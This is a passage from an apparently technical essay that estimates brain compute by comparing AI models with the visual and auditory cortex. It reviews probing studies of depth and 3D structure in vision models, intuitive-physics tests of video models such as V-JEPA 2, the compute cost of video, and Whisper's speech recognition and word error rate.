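Another check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced for language models. The network stays the same, but the researchers replace the real labels with random ones, which only the probe should be able to learn. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's skill as well as its materials. They define

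selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity suggests that the model encodes the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has exploited something irrelevant.

For a quantity such as distance, it is more natural to compare errors than accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the inputs to make the control task, and calculates

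error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

The result is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that does no better than the control.

How researchers shuffle the depth values matters because the bottom of a photograph usually shows something nearer than the top. If they swap whole depth maps between pictures, the readout can still learn this rule, so the control measures how accurate a readout can be with this rule alone. Shuffling every pixel separately removes the rule from the control, so a readout that has learned only this rule will look better than it should.

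Control tasks can also mislead, because a network's activity may make even random labels easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random word labels, only about 20 percentage points below its score on the real task. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

### Depth inside an image generator

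Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, probed the first version of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained it on pictures without depth information. To make a picture, it starts from random noise and removes some at each step, working on a compressed version that a separate decoder turns into pixels.

The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each. They discarded distorted and offensive pictures and those with no depth, such as flat comic art. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the readouts and the other 371 to test them. Nobody can measure distances in an invented scene, so they labelled the finished pictures with MiDaS, a model that estimates depth from a single picture. They used another program to mark the main object in each.

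They then trained a separate linear readout for each of 16 layers at each of the 15 steps. At the last step, the average error in depth was 0.47 on MiDaS's relative scale, about half the 0.95 that a network with random weights achieved at best. They scored the outline of the main object by dividing twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions by the sum of the two areas, so that a perfect match scores 1. The trained network scored 0.85 and the untrained one 0.30.

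Depth appeared early, with the error falling to 0.53 by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one picture of a hotel room, the readout showed the layout by step 5, while MiDaS couldn't detect it in the half-finished picture until step 11. The readout also found the outline of a main object as early as step 2. A linear readout from the decoder had an error of 0.96 at step 5 and 0.84 at the end, which suggests that depth is less accessible in the compressed picture and that the generator's main network computes it.

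To find out whether the generator uses this internal depth, the researchers edited it:

- They took a picture's depth map and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically.
- They ran the generator again with the same description and the same starting noise.
- During the first three steps, they adjusted the activations until the readout gave the shifted map.
- They let the generator finish the picture and used MiDaS to estimate its depth.

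They did this five times for each test picture, or 1,855 times in all. The depth in the new pictures differed from the depth they had asked for by a median of 0.63. The original pictures differed from it by 1.02, so the edits removed about 38% of the difference. Similar edits to the outline of the main object raised its overlap with the intended outline from 0.46 to 0.69.

Shifting a depth map also moves the objects in the picture, so these edits don't fully separate distance from position. In a few other examples, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the internal depth map and gradually increased its distance. The generator drew an extra object that looked further away, and sometimes made it smaller or blurrier. These examples are better evidence that the generator uses distance itself, but the researchers had to prepare each one by hand and reported no overall success rate.

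Another limitation is that errors are measured as disagreements with MiDaS, so we can't see mistakes that the generator and MiDaS share. A generator also creates the layout of its own picture, so it doesn't have to work out the layout of an existing scene as a perceiver does.

### Which models represent depth

Models that receive photographs are better suited to the functional estimates. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) froze 26 models and trained readouts for depth and for the direction a surface faces at each point. They used photographs of rooms, with distances measured by a depth camera, and photographs of single objects whose exact shapes were known.

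For depth, their main score is the percentage of pixels where the prediction is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. If a wall is 2 metres away, any answer from 1.6 to 2.5 metres counts as correct. For surface direction, the strictest score is the percentage of pixels where the prediction is within 11.25 degrees of the truth.

| Model | What its developers trained it to do | Depth in rooms (%) | Depth of objects (%) | Surface direction in rooms (%) |
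|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match crops and fill in patches, without labels | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| DeiT III | Name objects | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | Make pictures from text | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 |
| MiDaS | Estimate depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 |
| CLIP | Match pictures to captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 |

DeiT III matters most for the coverage premise because it is an ordinary classifier. Its developers trained it only to label images correctly, yet a readout could recover the approximate depth of 87% of the pixels in images of rooms. The readout did much worse on surface direction. ConvNeXt, another classifier trained on the same labels, scored 80.2% on depth in rooms but only 25.8% on surface direction, worse than CLIP. So we can't assume that a classifier has a particular kind of latent structure just because another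 one does.

CLIP's 52% is less impressive than it sounds. El Banani and colleagues think CLIP and MAE mostly capture rough regularities, such as floor pixels being close. The models' low scores for single objects fit this explanation, because objects photographed from many angles have fewer such regularities. But CLIP's training objective only partly explains its weakness. A version with a different design, also trained to match pictures to captions from the same collection, scored 78.1%, compared with 52.5%.

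MiDaS, the only model in the table trained on depth, scored below DINOv2. The researchers had replaced MiDaS's own output stage with their readout, so its probe score doesn't measure how well the complete system estimates depth. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage, since its developers used the collection of room photographs, without the depths, to help select its training pictures.

To find out how models get depth from a single picture, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, tested 20 of them on six cues that people use:

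- how close an object on the ground is to the horizon
- which shadow belongs to which object
- whether one object partly hides another
- where parallel lines seem to meet
- how large objects are in reality
- how fine a surface's texture looks, since it looks finer further away.

The researchers themselves scored about 95% on a sample of the tests. Depth Anything V2, a model built to estimate depth, had the highest average score of the models. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five, and CLIP came last. Most models trained on single pictures were weak on the texture cue. Three models trained on several views of the same scene ranked in the top four on it, perhaps because their training data showed the same surface from different distances and angles.

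Models that did well on the cues also tended to do well at estimating depth, but their scores on the cues correlated only weakly with their ImageNet accuracy. This is evidence against the optimistic assumption that models that classify better also do better on other visual tasks.

The correlation between cues and depth doesn't show that models use the cues to work out depth. When Danier and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on the cue tasks and added the resulting activations to the original ones, a linear readout's disagreement with human judgements of depth fell only from 12.0% to 11.7%. Adding random noise instead slightly increased the disagreement. The cues seem to help, but only a little in this experiment.

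Later models represent depth better. In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear readout from the largest model predicted depth more accurately than readouts from any of the other models compared. According to *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), simply adapting DINOv3 to estimate relative depth gives better results than the specialised Depth Anything models. Readouts can also find other spatial properties. *ImageNet3D* (2024) trained linear readouts to predict which way an object is facing, to within 30 degrees. Models trained without 3D labels did reasonably well, and DINOv2 did best.

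These improvements can require much more compute. The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion weights and divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 picture has 196 patches. Using each weight once for each patch takes about

7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 196 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP,

or 2,700 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs. An estimate can't combine the depth of DINOv3 with the running cost of EfficientNet-B2. The evidence for k and the value of C have to come from the same model, or at least from models that are known to represent the same things.

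### The same object from another side

A depth map describes only the surfaces that face the camera. Someone who walks round a chair also has to recognise that the leg now on the left is the one that was on the right. El Banani and colleagues tested vision models for this ability without training a readout. They took two pictures of the same object, matched points in one picture to the points in the other with the most similar activations, and checked whether the matches were the same points on the object.

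Using its last layers, DINOv2 got 90.6% of matches right when the views differed by less than 30 degrees, 45.9% when they differed by 60 to 90 degrees, and 32.0% when they differed by 90 to 120 degrees. Stable Diffusion did about as well on similar views, with 91.2% correct in its best layers, but fell to 11.1% on the most different ones.

Stable Diffusion's mistakes on chairs suggest why. It usually matched a leg with a leg and a seat corner with a seat corner, but often chose the wrong leg or corner. Its activations seem to combine what a part is with where it appears in the picture, for example "a chair leg on the right". El Banani and colleagues suspect this is related to a known fault in systems that use image generators to build 3D objects, where the systems sometimes produce animals with several faces.

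A model could fail this test and still have vision like ours. One theory of human vision, which El Banani and colleagues mention, says that people also store an object as a set of separate views. But in that theory the views are connected, and these models seem to lack such connections.

Models trained on video do better. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained readouts to predict each pixel's depth, the camera's movement and the position of every visible point in one 3D coordinate system shared by four frames. They tested several video generators and V-JEPA, a video model trained without labels. For comparison, they tested DINOv2, which received each frame separately, and Fast3R, a model trained on 3D data. The errors below are on relative scales, so they are comparable only within a column.

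| Model | Objects: depth error | Objects: position error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.209 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | 0.214 | 0.439 | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.151 | 0.284 | 0.323 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | 0.145 | 0.262 | 0.514 | 1.379 |

DINOv2's depth errors were slightly smaller than V-JEPA's, but its position errors on scenes were 79% larger. A model can give a good depth map for each frame without fitting the frames together into one scene. The best video generator, WAN2.1-14B, did better than Fast3R on the scenes and slightly worse on the objects. Fast3R's training data included the objects but not the scenes.

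More weights didn't always help. WAN's position error was 23% lower with 14 billion weights than with 1.3 billion, but the larger version also had better training data. In another family, CogVideoX, going from 2 billion to 5 billion weights raised the error by 2%. Huang and colleagues took their "true" positions from another model, VGGT, so their results have the same weakness as those based on MiDaS. *Feat2GS* (2024) avoids this problem by using the readout to build a 3D scene, rendering it from a new viewpoint, and comparing the image with a real photograph. This also tests how well the model represents texture, which depth maps leave out.

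Even video training seems to leave gaps in what a model learns about scene structure. *Geometry Forcing* (2025) uses a separate 3D model to guide the training of a video generator and make its scenes more consistent. There would be little reason to do this if ordinary video training already gave the generator everything it needed.

### How much of the work the readout does

A model's activity contains no information about a photograph that wasn't already in the photograph. A large enough readout could find depth directly in the pixels, as MiDaS does. So finding depth in the model's activity is informative only if the readout is simple.

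El Banani and colleagues used a non-linear readout that combines several layers, because they saw no reason why a model should store depth linearly. Danier and colleagues used a linear readout of the last layer on the same collection of rooms. DINOv2 scored 93.4% with the non-linear readout and 87.8% with the linear one, while CLIP scored 52.1% and 43.8%. The two groups' procedures differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the non-linear, multi-layer readout adds several percentage points, which is not enough to make CLIP a good model of depth.

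We can include the readout in the functional estimate. If the other premises hold, then

brain compute = (C + R) / (k × f),

where R is the compute the readouts need and k now includes the work they make possible. Suppose that naming objects is a tenth of the visual cortex's work and depth is another tenth. A readout that costs almost nothing raises k from 0.1 to 0.2 and halves the estimate. If the readout needs as much compute as the model, the top of the fraction doubles as well, and the estimate doesn't change.

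Linear readouts cost very little. In one of the layers that Chen and colleagues probed, there are 16 × 16 positions with 1,280 activations each. Multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results takes about

16 × 16 × 1,280 × 2 ≈ 655,000 FLOP,

which is less than a thousandth of what EfficientNet-B2 needs for one picture.

*DINOv2* (2023) uses a somewhat larger linear readout that chooses among 256 ranges of depth. A common mid-sized version of the model has about 86 million weights and 768 activations for each patch. On a picture with 256 patches, the model needs about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and the readout about 10⁸, or 0.2% as much. If the cortex's other visual tasks could use the same activity with as little extra compute, most of the compute would go to the shared stages.

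Huang and colleagues used a larger readout, with four blocks of two attention layers each, followed by three output stages. The blocks have eight attention layers in total, compared with 12 in the mid-sized version of DINOv2. They point out that when they apply the readout to DINOv2, it alone has to combine the frames. Every model had the same readout, so the comparison between models is still fair, but we can't ignore the readout's compute when we use the results to raise k.

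### Decodable, used and available

Evidence that a vision model has learned scene structure, such as depth, comes in three strengths. Depth is decodable if a simple readout can recover it from the frozen model. It is causally used if changing it inside the model changes the output in the corresponding way. It is available for behaviour if the complete system can act on it, for example by answering a question or reaching for an object, without researchers adding a readout.

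Most of the evidence above shows only that depth is decodable. This is still useful for the functional method, which looks for an amount of compute that is enough for the job. A frozen model with a readout that adds little compute is a working system whose compute we can count, whether or not the model used depth to name objects. But the readout has to be as accurate as a person, or the parity premise fails for depth even if the model matches people at naming. It also has to work on unfamiliar scenes, and researchers usually test readouts on pictures much like the ones they trained them on.

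Causal evidence, such as the edits to Stable Diffusion, makes it less likely that the readout depends on a coincidence in the test pictures. If the model's later layers use depth, the model must already represent it in a form they can use, so the estimator doesn't need to add anything for R for that use. But the evidence applies only to the edited model. It doesn't show that DeiT III uses depth to name objects, so it raises our confidence in k more for an image generator than for a classifier.

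Depth information would count most towards coverage if a system could use it in its behaviour, because the complete system would then do the task using only the compute needed to run it. Some current systems fail to do this. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen, a multimodal language model, on which of two objects is closer. In computer-drawn scenes where the objects' heights in the picture suggested the wrong answer, a readout of the model's activity for the two objects was right 99.0% of the time. The model's own answer was right only 42.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

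*CueClash* (2026) found a similar loss in two versions of Qwen3-VL, a family that did badly on BabyVision's puzzles. A readout of the activity entering the language part of the system accounted for 86% of the variation in depth, but the depth maps that the models produced lost much of this information. Some failures on the children's puzzles may therefore come from how these systems use what their visual part has computed, although neither study tested those puzzles.

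A failure of this kind is weak evidence about how much more compute a system would need. In the Qwen experiment, a small readout could recover the correct order almost every time, so the missing step takes few operations. Better training might be enough to get the system to use the information it already has. Such a system shouldn't get full credit for human-like depth perception, but we also shouldn't assume that the missing ability requires a much larger model.

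### Relative depth and reaching for a cup

Most of these experiments measure relative depth, such as a wall being twice as far away as a cup, but not how far away either of them is. They do this because a large object far away and a small one nearby can produce the same picture, as when a photograph of a doll's house looks just like a photograph of a real house. MiDaS's labels are relative for this reason. El Banani and colleagues put the depth of each object on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huang and colleagues removed the overall scale from their scenes.

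A person needs to know a cup's absolute distance to pick it up. The readouts for rooms do predict distance in metres, but partly because the rooms and the camera are similar throughout the collection. They are also too inaccurate for reaching. If the cup is 60 centimetres away, a prediction of 48 or 75 centimetres counts as correct because it is within a factor of 1.25, but a person who relied on it would miss the cup.

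Finding the missing scale might not take much compute. Because the eyes are a fixed distance apart, the shift between their images gives the actual distance to nearby objects, and the crude matching program described earlier finds such shifts with less compute than EfficientNet-B2 needs. But a standard image classifier receives only one picture. Reaching for the cup also requires its position relative to the hand, which changes whenever the eyes, the head or the hand moves.

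Latent structure therefore justifies a higher k for some models, but not a k of 1. If naming objects, judging relative depth and finding object boundaries were each a tenth of the visual cortex's work, k would be 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the estimate of 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from CoAtNet-7 would fall to about 9 × 10¹⁴. This assumes CoAtNet-7 represents all three about as well as people do, which we can't infer from DeiT III's results.

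## Does video understanding capture seeing over time?

To grab a cup sliding across a table, a person has to reach for where the cup will be. A single image doesn't show the cup's direction or speed, so an image classifier can't do the visual cortex's work of perceiving motion. A video model might be able to, in which case an estimate based on it could use a larger k, the fraction of the region's work that the model does.

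### What sight does with time

Motion processing begins in the eye. *Exploring normative models of the visual and auditory systems* (Klavinskis-Whiting, 2025) describes retinal ganglion cells called M-cells, which respond mainly to movement and changes in brightness, and others called P-cells, which mostly carry colour and fine detail. Their signals mix in V1 and V2, and the dorsal stream then carries motion information to the middle temporal area (MT).

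When a person turns their head, the image of the whole room slides across the retina. The brain has to separate this shift from the movement of things in the room. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, the brain must also keep track of it and predict when and where it will come out. To catch the ball, the person needs that prediction within a fraction of a second.

A video model receives a fixed number of frames, sampled at regular intervals. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), trained without labels, takes in 16 to 64 frames at about four per second. It divides the clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep, and turns each block into a list of numbers called a token. A 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels becomes 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 tokens.

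This input lacks much of what a person has. At four frames a second, a ball thrown at 10 metres a second travels 2.5 metres between frames, and a wheel that turns four times a second seems to stand still. The model has no access to anything that happened before the first frame. It also can't control where the camera points. When the camera moves, the model gets no separate signal about the movement, whereas a brain has a record of the commands it sent to the eyes and neck.

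### Learning by predicting hidden parts of a clip

V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in missing parts of a video, but it predicts a description of those parts instead of their pixels. The training works as follows:

1. A program hides large areas of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible tokens into new lists of numbers, the model's representation of them.
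3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these numbers and the positions of the hidden tokens, and predicts the representation of the hidden tokens.
4. A second encoder processes the complete clip, and the program compares its output for the hidden tokens with the prediction.

If x is the visible part of the clip, y is the complete clip and Δ marks the hidden positions, the error is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

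where E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the second encoder. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences over the hidden tokens. If the predictor outputs 2 and 5 where the second encoder outputs 3 and 3, the error is 1 + 2 = 3.

The two encoders could reduce the error to zero by giving the same output for every clip. To prevent this, the developers don't train the second encoder directly. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights, so it changes slowly.

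A model that predicts pixels has to predict every detail, including unpredictable ones such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead, so it can leave out those details and capture things like the path of a moving object.

To test what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a four-layer readout on its output. The readout chose the right label for 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a dataset whose labels mostly describe movements, such as throwing something. When predicting the next action in kitchen videos, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among five guesses, 44% higher than the previous best model. The encoder therefore represents a lot about motion, but these scores don't show how it compares with people.

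### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect of objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, and measuring which they look at for longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method for the first V-JEPA. They gave the model a few frames, had it predict the representation of the next ones, and compared the prediction with the representation of what actually came next:

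surprise = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖₁.

They repeated this throughout the video. To compare two nearly identical videos, they averaged the surprise over each one and counted the answer as correct if the impossible video had the higher average. To judge a single video, they used the highest surprise at any moment, because a complicated scene can have a high average even if nothing impossible happens.

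V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-drawn scenes. Guessing would score 50%. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real videos. On a separate part of IntPhys, it matched or beat people recruited online on every property tested. A small version with 115 million weights still scored over 85% on IntPhys.

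The results varied by property. On GRASP, a mid-sized V-JEPA scored 98.1% on whether objects need support, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. It did no better than untrained networks, within the margin of error, on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues think the low frame rate may be one reason. They also used whichever number of context frames scored best for each property, so the results reflect the model's performance under favourable settings.

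Success on IntPhys did not carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 videos with detailed backgrounds, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. The ball can keep rolling only if there is no brick, so a model can't succeed just by preferring one kind of movement.

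| | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) | Original IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |

The comparison between people and models isn't quite even. The human score is a majority vote of three people, which is usually more accurate than one person's judgement. But the models' main-set scores are the best of several runs. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 also did slightly better than chance mainly when comparing pairs of videos, whereas people judged one video at a time. The effects of these differences are too small to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

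The poor scores could mean that prediction error is a bad measure of what the model represents. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) therefore trained a linear readout to separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. With a large version of V-JEPA 2, the readout was right 57.9% of the time. In the Qwen experiment on depth, by contrast, a readout recovered nearly perfect information that the model failed to use. If V-JEPA 2 represents whether an event is possible, a linear readout can't easily recover it.

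Hristov and colleagues also found a case where surprise depended on how an object moved rather than on whether the movement was physically possible. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping or continuing to fall. The average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. So when there was a platform, the error was lower for the ball falling through it, which is impossible, than for the ball stopping. A single threshold for calling a video impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

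The location of the error matters too. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) measured it only where and when the impossible event was visible. For a small V-JEPA partway through training on videos from infants' head cameras, this local measure and the whole-clip measure gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. By the end of training, they agreed on about 89% of pairs. So a correct result from the whole-clip measure can come from parts of the clip where nothing impossible happened.

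For the functional method, these results justify giving models some credit for perceiving motion, but little for keeping track of hidden objects in realistic scenes. They don't give us a good value for r, the factor by which a model's compute would have to change to match people. Increasing the V-JEPA 2 encoder from 300 million to 1 billion weights raised its average on six classification tasks by only 1.5 points. *LikePhys* (Yuan, 2026) reports that larger video generators do better on tests of physics, but the trend is modest, and we can't extrapolate from it to human accuracy.

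### Perception, memory or language

People also use moving pictures to learn the layout of a place. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two objects are or in what order things appeared, and found that multimodal language models did worse than people. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports average scores of 34.0 for GPT-4o, 49.1 for a version of GPT-5 and 52.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A specialised system with about 10 billion weights scored 72.3 in *SpatialMind* (2026). Part of the score depends on how close a numerical estimate is, so a person with normal sight would lose points for misjudging the size of a room.

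A comparison on another spatial test, SpatialGen-Bench, shows how uneven the gap is. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) gives these scores for people and GPT-5.4:

| Ability | People (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 97.4 | 74.6 |
| Understanding | 85.7 | 44.3 |
| Reasoning | 77.9 | 56.6 |
| Interaction | 87.6 | 69.7 |
| Overall | 87.8 | 61.0 |

Newer general models still perform unevenly. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 91.6% of questions about depth and 97.6% about height, but only 27.4% about distance and 50.0% about translation (change of position). It scored 71.8% overall, slightly below the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.2%. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) found that the best of 27 models scored 33 points below the human average on questions about physical events and people's intentions.

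Some of these failures have little to do with vision. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) replaced the pictures with written descriptions of scenes. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, while people scored 74.4%. A model can therefore get spatial questions wrong even when it is given a description of the scene. *Show, Don't Tell* likewise attributes much of the gap to switching viewpoints and tracking how objects are related. Letting a model answer with a picture didn't remove the gap, since the best image generator scored 54.5%.

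Other failures look more like errors of perception. *PhyGround* (2026) includes a video that people rated 5 out of 5 for keeping solid objects from passing into each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1 for the same property and described severe clipping that wasn't visible. We can't tell from a few examples like this whether the visual part of the system misrepresented the objects or the language part produced a false explanation.

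Language can't explain all the failures on IntPhys 2, because V-JEPA 2 has no language part and does about as badly as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bordes and colleagues think memory is a likely cause, since the objects stay hidden longer than in earlier tests. But most of the multimodal language models they tested did worse when given more frames, which suggests that the models had trouble using a longer clip.

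A short window can also make a task impossible. Two of the three InfLevel-lab tests require information about the objects that appears only in an earlier video. Garrido and colleagues' models couldn't fit both videos in the window, so their failure on these tests doesn't show that they misrepresent gravity or solidity.

The compute estimate depends on why a model fails. If its language part fails to use good visual information properly, better training might be enough. But a longer window raises C, the compute needed to run the model, by an amount that depends on the model's design.

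### The cost of a second of video

We can estimate C for the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder, which has about 1 billion weights. *OmniRAS* (2026) lists 40 layers and 1,408 numbers per token for an encoder of this design. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels has 2,048 tokens. Using each weight once for each token takes

2,048 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP.

The encoder also compares every token with every other token and combines their contents. In each layer, this takes about 4 × 1,408 FLOP for each pair of tokens:

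2,048² × 4 × 1,408 × 40 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹² FLOP.

The total is about 5 × 10¹² FLOP per clip. At four frames a second, the clip lasts four seconds, so C is about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 60 times what EfficientNet-B2 uses for ten pictures a second, but a fortieth of what CoAtNet-7 uses at the same rate. These comparisons count multiplications and additions separately for all three models, which doubles the published figures for the two classifiers.

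People can still notice flicker at roughly 50 flashes a second, far above four frames a second, so the table also shows the compute needed at 50 frames a second. A camera would need about 100 frames a second to record both the light and the dark part of every flash. All the figures assume the same encoder and windows that don't overlap.

| Frames per second | Picture size (pixels) | Window | Tokens | C (FLOP/s) |
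|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 × 256 | 4 s | 2,048 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 384 × 384 | 4 s | 4,608 | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 256 × 256 | 16 s | 8,192 | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 384 × 384 | 16 s | 18,432 | 7.1 × 10¹² |
| 50 | 256 × 256 | 0.32 s | 2,048 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 256 × 256 | 4 s | 25,600 | 5.0 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 384 × 384 | 16 s | 230,400 | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ |

If the window stays at 16 frames, raising the frame rate from 4 to 50 frames a second increases the compute in proportion. But the window then covers only a third of a second, too short to keep track of a ball that spends one second behind the sofa. Keeping the four-second window takes 40 times as much compute as at four frames a second, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. In the last row, comparing and combining tokens accounts for about 96% of the compute.

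The highest figure is about 600 times the lowest. If the model matched everything the visual cortex does, and the visual cortex is 10% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain would be between 1.3 × 10¹³ and 7.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This range comes entirely from differences in how the video is sampled. It is almost as wide as the total adjustment Carlsmith makes to get from an image classifier to his middle estimate.

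The last row is also a poor guide to what seeing requires. Frames a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a program that processed mainly the changes could avoid most of the work. M-cells respond to changes in brightness, which suggests that the visual system does something similar. It is also unclear how long the window has to be. Assran and colleagues tried clips of 128 and 256 frames and found no improvement over 64, but they were testing whether the model could classify videos, which depends less on tracking hidden objects.

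Choosing the row with the least compute doesn't avoid the problem. V-JEPA 2's action-naming scores come from sparse frames, so they support a low C only for that task. Catching a ball requires a frame rate high enough to show where the ball is going, and none of the IntPhys 2 scores in the table above comes from a model running at 50 frames a second.

### Watching a clip and acting in time

FLOP/s of video is an average, and it leaves out delay. A computer that performs 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s can keep up with a stream of four-second clips, but it finishes each one four seconds after the clip ends. To finish within 0.2 seconds, it would need

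5 × 10¹² / 0.2 = 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s,

or 20 times as much. Most of this extra work comes from waiting for a whole clip and then processing it all at once. A model that stored its earlier results would only have to process the 256 newest tokens, at about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Doing that within 0.2 seconds takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, only two or three times the original figure.

V-JEPA 2's encoder can't store its results this way, because its representation of an early frame depends on later ones. Access to later frames also makes some tasks easier. A model can recognise a throw more reliably if the clip shows the ball leaving the hand and landing, but a person trying to catch the ball has to move before it lands. Processing a clip afterwards is therefore a reasonable substitute for vision when the task is to describe what happened, but a poor one for guiding a hand, unless the model does equally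 well with only the frames available when the hand has to move. Garrido and colleagues' surprise test applies this limit, since the predictor receives only earlier frames.

Assran and colleagues also used V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm. They froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-weight predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system uses the predictor to simulate many possible sequences of movements. It selects the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement, and plans again from a new picture.

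In three reaching tests in a new laboratory, with a single uncalibrated camera, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its goal. This is stronger evidence of usable spatial information than a depth readout, because the complete system acts on the information. But each movement covers at most about 13 centimetres, and the system waits for it to finish before choosing another, so it can't adjust a movement already under way, as a person can when the cup they're reaching for slides.

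Planning can also take more compute than watching. A single frame has 256 positions, so predicting the result of one candidate movement takes at least

300 million × 2 × 256 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

Trying a hundred candidates takes 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, three times the compute needed to encode a 16-frame clip. A brain may choose movements much more efficiently, and probably does much of that work outside the visual cortex. If C includes planning, the share f must also include the areas that plan and control movement.

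## Does speech recognition capture hearing?

Transcription software is easier to compare with people than video models are, because professional transcribers do the same job from the same recordings. The software's operations per second are also easier to count, since nobody has to choose a frame rate or picture size. But a transcript records only the words. Someone who hears a friend call from the next room also knows who is calling, from which direction, and whether the friend is angry.

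### From a recording to a sentence

OpenAI's Whisper is a typical modern ASR system. Its largest version, large-v3, has 1.54 billion weights, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). It turns up to 30 seconds of sound into text as follows:

1. A microphone measures the air pressure, and the program stores 16,000 values for each second.
2. The program takes a 25-millisecond slice of the recording every 10 milliseconds and calculates how much energy it has in each of 128 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram with 3,000 columns.
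3. The encoder, a network of 32 layers, merges the columns into 1,500 positions and compares the positions with one another. Its output is a list of 1,280 numbers for each position.
4. The decoder, another network of 32 layers, writes the text one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it scores every possible next piece, using both the encoder's output and the text so far.

The decoder therefore depends on language as well as sound. If noise hides a word, the decoder can favour one that often follows the words before it. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) points out that this can also produce words nobody said. The paper contrasts Whisper with simpler systems that choose the text for each moment without considering the rest of the output. Those systems make more linguistic mistakes and often need a separate language model to correct them.

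Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They count the fewest changes that would turn the correct text into the system's text, then divide by the number of words in the correct text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the correct text.

Suppose someone says "please don't call my sister before nine tonight" and the system writes "please call my sister before nine to night". The system has deleted "don't", replaced "tonight" with "to" and inserted "night". These three errors in eight words give a word error rate (WER) of 37.5%. The harmless split of "tonight" adds twice as much to the WER as the missing "don't", which reverses the meaning.

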